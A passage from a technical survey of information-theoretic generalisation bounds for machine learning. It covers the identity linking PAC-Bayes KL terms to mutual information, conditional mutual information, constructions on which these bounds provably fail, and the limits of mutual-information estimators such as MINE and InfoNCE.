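Let Q be the posterior that training produces from S, and let M be the average of Q over all the training sets one might have drawn. M is the marginal distribution of W, which gives the probability of ending up with particular weights before anyone has seen the data. For any prior P,

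E[KL(Q||P)] = I(S;W) + KL(M||P).

To prove this, split the log-ratio inside the KL divergence in two:

ln[Q(w)/P(w)] = ln[Q(w)/M(w)] + ln[M(w)/P(w)].

Averaging over the training set and over weights drawn from Q turns the left side into E[KL(Q||P)]. The first term on the right compares the distribution of W when S is known with its distribution when S is unknown, so its average is I(S;W). The second term depends only on the weights, whose distribution averaged over training sets is M, so its average is KL(M||P).

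Averaged over training sets, the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound equals I(S;W) + KL(M||P), where P is the prior and M is the average of the posteriors over training sets. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best prior is M, and mutual information is the average KL term under that prior. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) calls M the oracle prior. The PAC-Bayes theorem would allow M as a prior because M does not depend on the particular training set, but nobody can compute it because it depends on the unknown data distribution.

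The identity also implies that if I(S;W) is infinite, the average KL is infinite for every prior. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) illustrates this with a learner that outputs the exact mean of n Gaussian samples. The learner's posterior puts all its probability on one number, so the KL is finite only if the prior gives that number positive probability. A prior can give positive probability to at most countably many numbers, and the sample mean almost surely equals none of them.

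Frey and colleagues get a finite bound on the average gap by dividing the training set into blocks and measuring how much information each block alone carries about W. When 100 samples are split in half, each half carries 0.35 nats about the mean. This method works less well for high-probability guarantees. Frey and colleagues prove that a bound of this kind with the usual ln(1/δ) term cannot, in general, shrink faster than 1/ln n, even where the average bound shrinks as 1/√n.

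### Priors as codes

If the prior is P(h) = 2^(−L(h)) and the posterior puts all its probability on h, the KL divergence is ln[1/P(h)] = L(h) ln 2. McAllester's bound then becomes the code-length bound, except that it has ln(2√n/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). For n = 1,000, this adds 4.1 nats, or about 6 bits. The code-length bound avoids the extra term because it uses a union bound.

When a posterior covers many models, KL(Q||P) is the bits-back code length. In the earlier bits-back example, 64 of 1,024 possible models fit equally well, so this length was 4 bits instead of 10. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the shorter code lowers McAllester's limit on the gap from 0.084 to 0.070, but the guarantee covers the average over the 64 models instead of a single chosen one.

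*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses the information in the weights, I(S;W), as a training penalty. The objective is the cross-entropy loss plus β times I(S;W), with a KL divergence used as an upper bound on I(S;W). If β = 1, the objective with the KL term is the length of the variational code. Memorising a random ten-class label lowers the total cross-entropy loss by at most about ln 10 nats and adds about the same amount of information to the weights, so it reduces the objective only if β is below 1.

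On CIFAR-10 with random labels, Achille and Soatto found a sharp change from overfitting to underfitting where their theory predicted it. The information needed to fit random labels grew in proportion to the number of images, while the information needed to fit true labels levelled off.

I(S;W) is roughly a code length. Suppose a sender has the training set and shares a long random string with a receiver, who must end up with weights drawn from the posterior given that training set. Banerjee and Montúfar cite results showing that this takes about I(S;W) bits on average, with an overhead that grows only logarithmically. Requential coding selects its training batches in much the same way.

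### CMI as a data-dependent prior

CMI results from the same identity when the prior may depend on the pool of 2n examples. Such a prior can use every training example, but not the coin tosses that decide which examples in the pool are for training and which are ghosts. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) expresses this as a symmetry condition, which requires the prior to stay the same when the two members of any pair are swapped. CMI is the smallest average KL that such a prior can achieve.

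The best prior is the posterior averaged over all 2ⁿ outcomes of the coin tosses. If training is deterministic, this prior is spread over at most 2ⁿ networks and gives the trained network a probability of at least 2^(−n). The KL divergence is therefore at most n ln 2, even when the weights are continuous.

PAC-Bayes experiments with data-dependent priors usually split the training set instead, and Hellström and colleagues compare the two methods. Splitting lets the prior depend directly on some training examples, so a few examples can influence the weights strongly while the bound's complexity term stays small, provided the remaining examples add little to it. With conditional mutual information (CMI), the prior can depend on every example but not on which ones were used for training, so the complexity term depends on how much the weights change when an unused "ghost" example replaces a training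 example.

Splitting the data is more practical than using a prior that depends on the pool. Computing a high-probability bound directly with such a prior requires n labelled ghost examples, and training cannot use the bound's KL term as a penalty, because the ghost examples would then influence the weights.

Pool-dependent priors have a theoretical advantage, however. Grünwald and colleagues prove that, for a learner that minimises training error, the average gap can be of order CMI/n instead of √(CMI/n). Their result requires that classifiers almost as accurate as the best one make almost the same mistakes as it does, as they do, for example, when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong at random. Unlike the linear bound of Steinke and Zakynthinou, their bound remains useful when noise keeps the training error high.

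### A common source for the bounds

Tong Zhang proved an exponential inequality in 2006 that yields both the PAC-Bayes and the mutual-information bounds. For a loss between 0 and 1, fix a number β > 0 and define

R = nβ × gap − KL(Q||P) − nβ²/8,

where the gap is an average over Q. A consequence of Zhang's inequality is that E[e^R] ≤ 1 over the draw of the training set. Banerjee and Montúfar derive the two kinds of guarantee from it.

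*The average gap.* The exponential function is convex, so E[R] ≤ 0. Rearranging gives

E[gap] ≤ E[KL(Q||P)]/(nβ) + β/8.

The best β turns the right side into √(E[KL(Q||P)]/(2n)). With the oracle prior, this is Xu and Raginsky's bound.

*High probability.* By Markov's inequality, R is at most ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, and therefore

gap ≤ [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)]/(nβ) + β/8.

At 95% confidence, the only new term is ln 20, or about 3 nats. One can tune β freely in the first bound, because the average KL is a fixed number. In the second, the KL depends on the training set, so anyone who tunes β after seeing the data must account for the choice with a union bound. Banerjee and Montúfar point out that two results published by Hellström and Durisi in 2020 left out this correction and were incorrect as stated.

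Hellström and colleagues show that a similar inequality gives a single-draw guarantee. It replaces the KL divergence with ln[Q(W)/P(W)], where W is the weights actually drawn. If training is deterministic and the set of models is finite, Q(W) = 1, and this log ratio is again the code length of the trained model.

### One problem in every weight-based framework

Suppose a deterministic learner chooses among 1,024 classifiers using n = 1,000 training examples. Over random draws of the training set, it returns classifier 1 with probability 0.9, and otherwise one of the other 1,023 with equal probability.

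Since the training set determines the classifier, I(S;W) equals the entropy of W. It takes 0.47 bits on average to indicate whether the result is classifier 1, and one time in ten it takes another 10 bits to say which of the others it is. The average total is 1.47 bits, or 1.02 nats. The table uses δ = 0.05 for the high-probability bounds and the code-length form for every prior.

| Method | Cost (bits) | Limit on the gap | Guarantee |
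|---|---|---|---|
| I(S;W) | 1.47 | 0.023 | Average over training sets |
| CMI | At most 1.47 | At most 0.045 | Average over training sets |
| Uniform prior, or a 10-bit code | 10 | 0.070 | 95% confidence |
| Code with a 1-bit word for classifier 1 and 11-bit words for the rest | 1 or 11 | 0.043 or 0.073 | 95% confidence |
| Prior equal to M | 0.15 or 13.3 | 0.039 or 0.078 | 95% confidence |

(Where a cell has two figures, the first applies when training returns classifier 1.)

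The identity holds in this example. With M as the prior, the average code length is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 13.3 = 1.47 bits. With the uniform prior P, it is 10 bits, and the difference of 8.53 bits is KL(M||P).

The mutual-information bound is the smallest in the table, but it allows a gap of 0.23 whenever training returns one of the rarer classifiers, provided there is no gap the rest of the time. A small I(S;W) also gives only a weak high-probability guarantee. If we know that I(S;W) is 1.47 bits but not which classifiers are likely, we can use Markov's inequality to limit how improbable the returned classifier is. Banerjee and Montúfar describe this argument, which here bounds the gap at about 0.12 with 95% confidence, a worse bound than the uniform prior gives.

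CMI cannot exceed I(S;W), because I(S;W) equals CMI plus the information that W contains about the pool as a whole. But the CMI bound has a larger constant, so it improves on 0.023 only if CMI is below 0.37 bits, a quarter of I(S;W).

Using M as the prior requires knowing that training favours classifier 1, but the prior can also be a guess. If someone wrongly guesses that training favours classifier 2 and gives it a prior probability of 0.9, the bound is still valid but looser, at 0.078 whenever training returns classifier 1.

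### From hidden layers to weights

The bottleneck's link to these frameworks depends on the encoder. Yang and colleagues let X stand for all the training inputs and T for all their representations, and show that

I(X;T) ≤ I(X;T|encoder) + I(X;encoder).

The first term on the right is the usual bottleneck quantity, which treats the encoder as fixed. The second measures how much the encoder depends on the training inputs. If the weights take only finitely many values, as they do on a computer, a code length limits the second term:

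I(X;encoder) ≤ H(encoder) ≤ H(W) ≤ E[L(W)].

The first inequality holds because information about a discrete quantity cannot exceed its entropy. The second holds because the weights determine the encoder, and the third because no prefix code has an average length below the entropy. The same chain limits I(encoder;S), the term that Kawaguchi and colleagues added to the bottleneck bound.

Suppose the 1,024 classifiers combine 32 encoders with 32 output layers, so classifier 1 shares its encoder with 31 others. The entropy of the encoder, H(encoder), is 0.94 bits, and the entropy of the whole classifier, H(W), is 1.47 bits. The code with 1-bit and 11-bit words has an average length of 2 bits.

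Yang and colleagues conclude that a model whose weights have a short code is also compressive in the sense of the modern bottleneck, but the chain supports this only for the encoder term. An encoder that passes every image through unchanged has a very short description because it has nothing to learn, yet it keeps all the information in each input.

A low I(X;T) does not imply a short code for the weights. The memorising encoder of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues keeps only one bit per image, but its weights have to store the training labels.

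Achille and Soatto had earlier found a tighter connection for networks with noisy weights. In the version given in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), a single layer computes T by multiplying the input X by a weight matrix, and

g ≤ [I(X;T) + TC(T)]/dim(T) ≤ g + c.

Here X is one input, dim(T) is the number of units in the layer, and TC(T) is the total correlation, which is zero only if the units are independent. The number g rises with the information per weight, and c is at most 1 and shrinks as the layer's input gets larger. (The 2017 statement has g increasing with exp(−I(S;W)/number of weights), but the conclusion requires g to decrease with it.) The connection exists because noise limits both what the weights can store about the training set and how precisely the layer can transmit its input.

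Achille and Soatto argue that SGD limits the information in the weights, and that the compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported would follow from this. The result depends on assumptions about how noise in the weights is distributed, and a network with fixed weights has no such noise. Even under those assumptions, a low I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and the representation, does not imply that the weights contain little information. Their bound limits only the sum of I(X;T) and TC(T), the total correlation among the units of the representation. If the units are strongly correlated, I(X;T) can be low while the weights contain a lot of information about the training set.

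### The frameworks compared

| Quantity | What it compresses | Reference | Guarantee | What one must know to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(S;W) | The training set, into the weights | M, the average posterior over all training sets | Average gap | The data distribution |
| CMI | The choice of training examples from a pool, into the weights | The average posterior over all ways of splitting the pool | Average gap; high-probability versions exist | The data distribution; an estimate needs labelled ghosts and many training runs |
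| KL(Q\|\|P) | The change from prior to posterior | A prior fixed without the data in the bound | High probability, for the average over Q | The training set, P and Q |
| L(h) | The trained model | A code fixed before training | High probability, for one model | The training set and the length of the model's codeword |
| Prequential regret | The training labels | The code length of the same labels under the final model | No useful one so far | The training set and a series of training runs |
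| I(X;T) | Each input, into a hidden layer | The average distribution of T over inputs | None alone; high probability with an encoder term | The data distribution, and a noise level or bin width if the network is deterministic |

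## Learning problems on which the bounds provably fail

An information-theoretic bound fails on a learning problem if an algorithm provably generalises there but the information quantity is so large that the bound, though valid, is useless. Typically the generalisation gap shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, but the information grows in proportion to n, so a bound of the form √(information/n) does not shrink. Proving that the algorithm generalises then requires another theory, such as stability.

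Most of these results are worst-case statements. They show that for every learner of a given kind, there is a data distribution on which the bound fails. That distribution may differ from one learner to another.

### Thresholds on a line

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to N, and the label is 1 for every input at or above an unknown threshold and 0 below it. A learner can pick any threshold that fits the training data. Livni and Moran note in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that such a learner needs fewer than 50 examples to get below 25% error with 99% confidence, however large N is.

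The information does depend on N. In *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017), Bassily, Moran and colleagues proved that every learner that outputs a threshold with no training errors reveals at least (log log N)/n² bits on some distribution, up to a constant factor. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removed the n² from this bound. For a deterministic learner, the 2017 proof has three steps.

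1. *Make a table.* Consider training sets in which the only informative examples are an input i with label 0 and a larger input j with label 1. The learner must choose a threshold between them. Write its choice in row i and column j.
2. *Find a varied row or column.* Each time N doubles, some row or column gains a new value. The lower half of the range already has a row with many different thresholds, and the upper half has a column with many. The cell where they cross holds a threshold from one half or the other, so it is new to either the row or the column. If N = 2^k, some row or column therefore has at least k/2 different thresholds above the diagonal.
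3. *Choose the distribution.* If it is a row, fix i and let j vary at random over the columns with different thresholds. The learner's output then identifies j, which is worth log₂(k/2) bits. The factor 1/n² appears because the training set has this form only with a probability of about 1/n².

The growth is extremely slow. For inputs stored in 64 bits, log₂ log₂ N is only 6. The result also applies only to a learner designed without knowledge of the input distribution. A learner designed for a known distribution can use, say, only 100 thresholds that divide it into equal parts. Bassily and colleagues prove that, with a known input distribution, any class of VC dimension d has an accurate learner that reveals only about d log n bits.

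Livni and Moran extended the failure to PAC-Bayes and to learners of every kind, including those that make training errors or output something other than a threshold. For any learner and any number K, there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the KL divergence exceeds K or the population error exceeds 25%. On that distribution, this holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

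The proof uses Ramsey theory, which shows that any large enough structure contains regular patterns. Here the pattern is a large set of inputs on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the training points, not on their exact values. If the true threshold is in the middle of this set, an accurate learner's probability of predicting 1 must rise from near 0 to near 1 along the line, so it must jump by roughly 1/n or more at some training point. If that point moves anywhere between its neighbours, the jump moves with it. Each position produces a noticeably different posterior, and no single prior can be close to all of them.

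The theorem needs an extremely large N, because the lower bound takes the logarithm of N n times in succession. For 64-bit inputs, the result is below 1 after five base-2 logarithms. Livni and Moran describe this mild dependence on N as perhaps the biggest caveat. CMI avoids the problem. A learner that puts the threshold at the smallest training input labelled 1 depends on only one example, so its CMI is at most ln(2n) for any N.

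### Gradient descent on convex losses

CMI also fails in stochastic convex optimisation, where the weights lie in a ball of radius R and the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights that changes by at most L per unit of distance. With small enough steps, gradient descent has an expected gap of order LR/√n regardless of the number of weights. The proof uses uniform stability, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes the loss.

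Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, adapted the information bounds to this setting. Their CMI version limits the expected generalisation gap to LR√(8 CMI/n), but they also found a simple problem on which it fails.

Each example is a list of 2n² numbers, all zero except a 1 in a random position. The loss is minus the weight at that position, and L = R = 1. Gradient descent takes n² steps of size 1/(n√n), starting from zero. If the training examples all have different positions, it ends with a weight of 1/√n at each of those positions and zero everywhere else. With n = 10,000, the loss is −0.01 on every training example and 0 on almost any new example, so the gap is about 0.01.

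Anyone with the pool of 2n candidates can now identify the training set. The chance that no two candidates share a position is about 37%, and otherwise only a few do, so the non-zero weights and the non-zero losses each mark almost every training example. CMI, evaluated CMI and their individual-sample forms all come close to their maximum of ln 2 nats per example, and I(S;W) is at least as large as CMI. The bound is about 2.35 for every large n, although no gap can exceed 2 because the loss lies between −1 and 1. Two losses that can be told apart contribute a full bit of mutual information, even if they differ by only 0.01.

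### Why added noise does not rescue the bound

One could blur these marks by adding Gaussian noise to the final weights. The bound for the original weights would then be the bound for the noisy weights plus a term for how much the noise changes the loss. Haghifam and colleagues constructed a second problem on which this method fails at every noise level, even if the level is chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

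Each example is a long list of random bits, and the number of weights grows exponentially with n. With n = 20, the construction has about 629 million weights, and about 600 positions are zero in all 20 training examples. One term of the loss keeps a weight near zero if any training example has a 1 in its position. Another pushes the weights at the all-zero positions one step, here 0.005, away from zero. These positions reveal the training set, because the probability that an unseen example has zeros in all 600 of them is only 2^(−600).

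Adding noise with a standard deviation of just 0.00004 to each of 629 million weights moves the weight vector a distance of about 1. This distance equals the radius of the ball and is enough to change the loss substantially. The marks are more than 100 times larger than this noise, so they remain readable. Noise large enough to hide them would ruin the model.

Haghifam and colleagues proved that PAC-Bayes bounds using the oracle prior, or the corresponding pool-dependent prior, fail on the same problem with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. They left open whether some other prior could give a tighter high-probability bound.

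### Problems on which every accurate learner reveals its data

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) shows that on some problems the weights of any accurate learner, not just gradient descent, must contain a lot of information about the training sample. The loss is the squared distance between the weights and an example whose d coordinates are each ±1/√d, so the task is essentially to estimate a mean. If a learner needs n examples to get within ε of the best possible loss, then on some distribution the mutual information I(S;W) between the sample and the weights is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors.

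The result is stronger for learners whose training loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The mutual information is then at least of order d/n, so the bound of Xu and Raginsky is at least of order √d/n, which is about 1 for 1,000 examples and a million weights, ignoring constants. A classical bound that covers all weights in the ball at once is of order 1/√n, or about 0.03, for any number of weights, so it still guarantees generalisation on this problem, where the mutual-information bound fails.

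In 2024 Idan Attias and colleagues proved a similar result for CMI, as Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi explain in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025). In their problem, the loss is linear and the number of weights is much larger than n. At the smallest sample size that allows accurate learning, every accurate learner has a CMI of order n on some distribution. An adversary who sees the weights and knows the distribution can identify a fixed fraction of the training set with probability at least 1/3. The adversary's chance of wrongly naming any unseen example is arbitrarily small.

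The simplest accurate learner shows how this is possible. Suppose the weights are the average of n training examples, each a list of d random values of ±1/√d. The dot product of the weights with an example is about 1/n for a training example and about 0 for a new one, with random fluctuations of about 1/√(nd) in both cases. For n = 1,000 and d = 64,000, the signal is 0.001 and the fluctuations are about 0.000125, so it is easy to tell which examples were used in training, even though the generalisation gap is only 0.001.

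*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) shows that the failure extends to bounds based on the information in the difference between the two losses of each pair, one of the smallest quantities in the CMI family. The result covers a class of linear predictors that includes logistic regression with a squared penalty on the weights, and it needs only a number of weights proportional to n. At the optimal sample size, for every accurate learner in the class, there is a distribution on which these differences reveal on the order of n bits.

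### Repairs based on stability and compression

In 2023 Wang and Mao combined information with sample-conditioned hypothesis stability. Their bound essentially scales the information term by how much the loss changes when one training example is replaced, instead of by the loss's full range. In the first gradient descent problem, replacing an example changes the loss on that example by 1/√n. With ln 2 nats of information per example, a bound of this form is about 1.18/√n, or 0.0118 for n = 10,000, close to the true gap of 0.01.

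This recovers the right rate, but almost entirely because of stability. In the same problem, stability alone limits the expected gap to about 1/√n, even when the information is at its maximum. Yueksel reaches a similar conclusion about loss differences. Scaling the bound by their typical size gives the right order on average over a family of distributions, but so does their root-mean-square size without any information term.

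Sefidgaran and colleagues instead compress the weights before measuring the information. They multiply the weights by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, add noise to these numbers or round them, and compute the CMI of the result. They project the compressed weights back to the original space and add any difference between the original and rebuilt models' average generalisation gaps to the bound. The random matrix does not depend on the data, which makes this difference easier to control.

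For linear losses, compressing the weights to a single number is enough, and the bound becomes 8LR/√n. This bound applies to the first gradient descent problem, where it equals 0.08 for n = 10,000, and to Livni's problem and those of Attias and colleagues. It does not apply to the second gradient descent problem, whose loss is not linear. For a wider family of problems, including non-convex ones, the bound shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/4).

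The repair shows that the failure is not inherent in CMI, but it explains little about why a particular algorithm generalises, because the same bound holds for every algorithm. A direct argument gives a tighter bound that also holds for every algorithm. With a linear loss, the gap for any weights in the ball is at most LR times the distance between the average training example and the true mean, and the expected distance is at most 1/√n when the examples have length at most 1.

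Sefidgaran and colleagues also question whether memorisation is necessary. For the linear problem, they turn any learner into a compressed one with nearly the same average gap. No adversary can reliably recover a fixed fraction of the training set from the compressed learner, because an adversary that recovers this fraction with probability q also has at least probability q of wrongly naming an unseen example as a training example. However, the compressed learner's weights lie far outside the original ball, while the theorem of Attias and colleagues concerns weights inside it, so both results can hold.

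### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Michael Gastpar and colleagues asked whether a better formula could avoid such failures. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the population error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), they prove that no bound computed from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting, where the class of models can fit the training data in many ways.

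To see why, suppose there are a million possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and the network can represent any labelling. We can compare two situations, each with 50,000 distinct training inputs.

- Nature picks a labelling at random, and the algorithm happens to output exactly that labelling. The population error is 0.
- Nature picks a labelling at random, and the algorithm outputs a random labelling that agrees with it on the training set. The population error is about 47.5%.

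The training set and the trained model have the same joint distribution in both situations, so a bound computed from them also has the same distribution in both. A bound that is valid in the second situation must usually be at least about 47.5%, which makes it very loose in the first.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm does well on certain families of distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions, even if the bound uses knowledge of the algorithm. For an algorithm that performs at chance on every problem, a bound of 50% is tight.

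The theorem does not rule out tight bounds that use additional assumptions or data. A bound may be tight only for distributions with some stated property. Choosing a PAC-Bayes prior or a code for models implicitly makes such an assumption, since the bound can be tight only when training produces models that have high probability under the prior or short descriptions in the code. A test-set bound uses additional labelled data. I(S;W) and CMI depend on the unknown distribution, so the theorem does not rule out exact formulas such as that of Dong and colleagues, but nobody can compute those from the training set alone.

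### From worst cases to trained networks

The threshold results hardly matter for real networks, because they depend on numerical precision far beyond what computers use. The convex problems are closer to practice because they have more parameters than training examples, as networks usually do. But the first gradient descent problem gives almost every example a position of its own, and the other constructions make the coordinates of each example independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated.

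In the averaging example, if the data vary about equally in k independent directions, the trace left by one of n training examples is about √(k/n) times the size of the random fluctuations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so even if they were all independent, the ratio for 50,000 images would be about 0.25, and correlations between pixels make it smaller. But a deep network can compute many more features than it has inputs, so this calculation does not rule out the same effect in its hidden layers.

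Haghifam and colleagues say their results cast doubt on using Gaussian noise to analyse deep learning. This approach fails in their construction because the loss is sensitive to noise in very many directions. Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST networks tolerated enough noise to give a non-vacuous bound, so real networks need not behave like the worst case.

The choice of loss also matters. The failures in convex problems rely on tiny differences in a continuous loss, which can identify training examples while barely affecting the generalisation gap. Classification error has no such differences because each prediction is either right or wrong. An accurate network's errors therefore reveal little about its training set, but its cross-entropy losses on the same images could still identify much of it.

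## Why the quantities are hard to measure

Testing whether a real network behaves like these examples requires measuring how much information its weights, losses or hidden layers contain. Underestimating that information makes a generalisation bound too small. If an estimator gave 250 nats when the true figure was 25,000, Xu and Raginsky's bound for 50,000 training examples would limit the gap to 5 percentage points, when the correct limit is 50. A valid bound therefore needs an upper limit on the information, but most estimators of mutual information give a lower limit or a figure that could be wrong in either direction.

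### What samples can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that uses N samples of two random quantities to compute a lower bound on their mutual information, if the bound must hold with 99% confidence for every distribution. When N is at least 50, the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, even if the true value is in the thousands. For N = 50,000, this limit is 26.6 nats, or 38 bits.

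The limit for a KL divergence KL(p||q) is ln N, which is 10.8 nats or 15.6 bits for N = 50,000. It applies even to someone who knows p exactly and only has to sample from q. The proof compares q with a distribution that is hard to distinguish from it.

1. Let q* be a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. Every outcome is at least 1/N times as likely under q* as under p, so KL(p||q*) is at most ln N.
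2. With probability at least ¼, all N samples from q* come from its q component. They then look exactly like samples from q.
3. A method that is valid for q* must usually return at most ln N on such samples. It must therefore do the same when the samples really come from q.

The proof for mutual information relies on the birthday paradox. If a quantity has far more than N² possible values, N samples rarely contain a repeat. We then cannot tell from the samples whether the number of possible values is a few times N² or infinite, so the entropy might be only slightly above 2 ln N. For discrete quantities, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy. The proof extends to continuous quantities by dividing their values into bins.

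A sample for estimating I(X;T) is one input with its hidden representation, so 50,000 samples are easy to collect. I(S;W) is much harder to estimate because each sample is an entire training run on a fresh dataset. With a thousand runs, a method that assumes nothing about the distribution could certify at most 18.8 nats. Such a method would need about e^57,500 runs to certify the 115,000 nats in a network that has memorised random CIFAR-10 labels. One can derive the 115,000 nats without sampling, but only because the labels are known to be random.

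Samples alone cannot provide an upper bound either. Suppose a training procedure copies a continuous-valued image exactly into the weights once in a billion runs. I(S;W) is then infinite, but a thousand runs would almost certainly include no such copy. A method that must be valid for every procedure cannot rule out such rare copying, so it cannot give a finite upper bound.

### Contrastive and neural estimators

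InfoNCE, a popular estimator, trains a network to pick which one of k candidate values of Y belongs with a given value of X. The estimate is ln k minus the network's cross-entropy loss on this task. The loss cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed ln k. The candidates usually come from the same training batch, which makes k the batch size. A batch of 128 limits the estimate to 4.85 nats, or 7 bits, and raising that ceiling by one bit requires doubling the batch.

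MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, has no such ceiling. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which also underlies the mutual-information and PAC-Bayes bounds. It trains a network f to maximise

average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs).

With exact averages, this never exceeds the mutual information, and it is lower if f is not the best possible function. With samples, the exponential means the second term can depend heavily on rare pairs. Suppose f is 20 for one shuffled pair in a million and 0 for the rest. The second term should be 6.2 nats. A sample of 50,000 shuffled pairs has a 95% chance of missing the rare pair, which makes the term zero and the estimate 6.2 nats too high. If the sample contains it once, the term is 9.2 nats and the estimate is 3 nats too low. The estimate is therefore unstable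 and not a reliable lower bound.

Belghazi and colleagues claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate of mutual information. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof, which applied Hoeffding's inequality to e^f without accounting for how large e^f can be. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the range of f.

They also compared estimators on two correlated lists of 128 Gaussian numbers, whose mutual information has a simple formula. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on 128 pairs at a time. The table gives the results in nats.

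| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These are best-case results, because McAllester and Stratos used the true values to tune every method.

The last column shows the method they propose, which fits one model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second model's average code length from the first's. Each code length is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference between them can overestimate or underestimate the mutual information. The table's results use a Gaussian model, which matches the true distribution, but a logistic model that doesn't match it was about as accurate.

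On real text, the method estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs, it gave about −2.5 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative.

### Newer estimators on problems with known answers

Testing an estimator requires data whose mutual information is known. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) describes the main ways to construct such data. One method maps a few variables to high-dimensional data, such as images, using invertible functions that leave the mutual information unchanged. Another pairs real images or texts from the same class. If the two members of a pair share only their class, and the class is easy to recognise, the mutual information equals the entropy of the class, or 3.3 bits for ten equally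 common classes. This method uses realistic data but tests only whether an estimator can detect classes.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) began by testing the estimators with practically unlimited data, so that they could not overfit. Even then, InfoNCE levelled off at about 7 bits on Gaussian data, and SMILE, a variant of MINE that clips extreme values, overestimated mutual information when the true value was large.

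Some recent methods do much better. *InfoBridge* (2025) uses bridge matching, a relative of the diffusion models that generate images. In tests with 100,000 training samples, 20 to 160 dimensions and true mutual information from 10 to 80, its estimates came closest to the true values, while MINE and InfoNCE failed when the mutual information was high. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) adapts the idea to data with a finite number of values. With 10,000 training samples, its estimates remained accurate as the number of dimensions and categories grew, while other neural estimators began to fail early. The paper also includes a test on 32 × 32 pixel images.

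This is consistent with the theorem. No method can certify more than 28 nats from 100,000 samples, but an estimator that suits the data can still give an estimate close to the true value when that value is higher. These advances may help with I(X;T) in networks with added noise, where samples are easy to generate. They help much less with I(S;W), because no one can train a network 100,000 times on fresh datasets, and the network may have millions of weights.

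### Fitting Gaussians to trained weights

*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* approximates I(S;W) from a few training runs by assuming a shape for the weight distribution. It uses SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights SGD reaches over successive epochs.

1. Train a network on each of several datasets, and fit a Gaussian p(w|s) to the weights from each dataset s.
2. Draw random weights w from each Gaussian.
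3. For each draw, compute ln p(w|s) minus the average of ln p(w|s′) over all the datasets s′, including s itself.
4. Average the results.

The definition of mutual information averages the probabilities p(w|s′) over datasets before taking the logarithm. With five datasets, an estimate computed this way cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.6 nats, because the Gaussian that produced w is always one of the five. Kawaguchi and colleagues average the logarithms instead, which is numerically more stable and removes this limit. With enough independent datasets and correct Gaussians, the result is an upper bound on I(S;W), but it may be very loose.

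Suppose a network has a single weight, which varies with a standard deviation of 0.01 within a run, while its mean varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 between datasets. The true mutual information is 2.3 nats. With five independent datasets, the estimate would average 80 nats.

For CIFAR-10, Kawaguchi and colleagues used five training sets of 15,000 images each, taken from the same 50,000. If they chose the sets independently, any two share about 4,500 images. The overlap probably makes the trained weights more alike than they would be with non-overlapping sets, which lowers the estimate.

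The method also assumes that the variation within one run represents the randomness of training. With a fixed seed, training has no randomness, so the spread of the Gaussian comes from the method rather than the learner. A single Gaussian cannot represent runs that start from different initial weights and end in different regions. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore also tried averaging over several initialisations.

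In a small test with two-dimensional inputs, the weight estimate was multiplied by a constant so that its average matched that of the bottleneck term. Both terms are in the same units, so accurate estimates would not need rescaling. Estimates that do need it may still rank networks usefully, but their size in nats means little, and putting them into a bound does not give a guarantee.

### Counting over repeated training runs

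Evaluated CMI is easier to estimate because each term concerns only one pair of examples and one coin toss. Harutyunyan and colleagues measured predictions, and Hellström and Durisi measured losses. Both groups retrained their networks on many random splits of the same pool. For each pair, they counted how often each combination of outcomes and coin toss occurred, and calculated the mutual information from these frequencies.

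For the handwritten digits, both teams used five pools with 30 splits each, or 150 training runs for every dataset size. For CIFAR-10, Harutyunyan and colleagues used one pool with 40 splits, and Hellström and Durisi used two. Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments took two to three days on 16 graphics processors.

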